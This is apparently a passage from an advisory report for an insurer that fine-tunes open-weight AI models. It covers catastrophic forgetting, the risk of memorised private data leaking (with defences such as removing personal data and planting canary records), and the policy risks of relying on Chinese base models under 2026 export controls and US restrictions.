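Tuning can make a model worse at work that the training didn't cover. For example, models trained to reproduce drawings lost some of their ordinary programming skill. AWS warns of this risk, known as "catastrophic forgetting", and lets customers of its Nova service mix general training data with their own to reduce it. LoRA can also help. Dan Biderman and colleagues found in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) that it preserved a model's other abilities better than full fine-tuning, though the model learned less programming and mathematics. An insurer that uses one model for several jobs should retest it on all of them after each round of training.

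Models can also repeat private information from their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered 604 memorised passages from GPT-2. Some contained names and phone numbers, and some had appeared in only one training document. Claims files contain addresses, bank details and sometimes medical records. The insurer should remove these before training wherever the decision doesn't depend on them. It can also plant a few invented customers in the data and check whether prompts can get the finished model to reveal their details. Facts that change or that only some staff may see are better kept in a searchable database, which can check a user's permissions.

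### Dependence on Chinese base models

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so Chinese and US policies both affect which models an organisation can build on. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through an online service.

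荣 (2026) reports in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that the controls would apply to models with at least two trillion parameters, models trained with at least 10^26 operations and models that rank among the world's top ten. Kimi K3 exceeds the size threshold, but its open version would stay available because technology that is already public is exempt. China also introduced a temporary requirement for exporters to register before the final rules take effect.

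So far, the proposal has not stopped new releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing has no plan to cut off the supply now but has made clear that it could.

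American policy is at least as uncertain. In October, the United States ordered its federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). An official panel had earlier approved adding DeepSeek to a trade blacklist, but as of June the administration had held off (Stan, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, 2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes growing pressure on Chinese developers' access to chips and to the outputs of American models, which could slow their future releases.

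An American model may have been trained partly on data from a Chinese one. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, in the last phase of training the first Inkling. A customer that objects to any Chinese involvement would need to ask about the training data as well as the developer.

Neither government can remotely delete weights that an insurer has already downloaded, though new rules could restrict how the insurer uses them. The larger risk is that the next good base model never becomes available. The insurer can prepare by storing the current weights and licence. It can also run its test set on Ergo or another non-Chinese model each time it retrains, so that it knows in advance how much accuracy it would lose if it were forced to switch.
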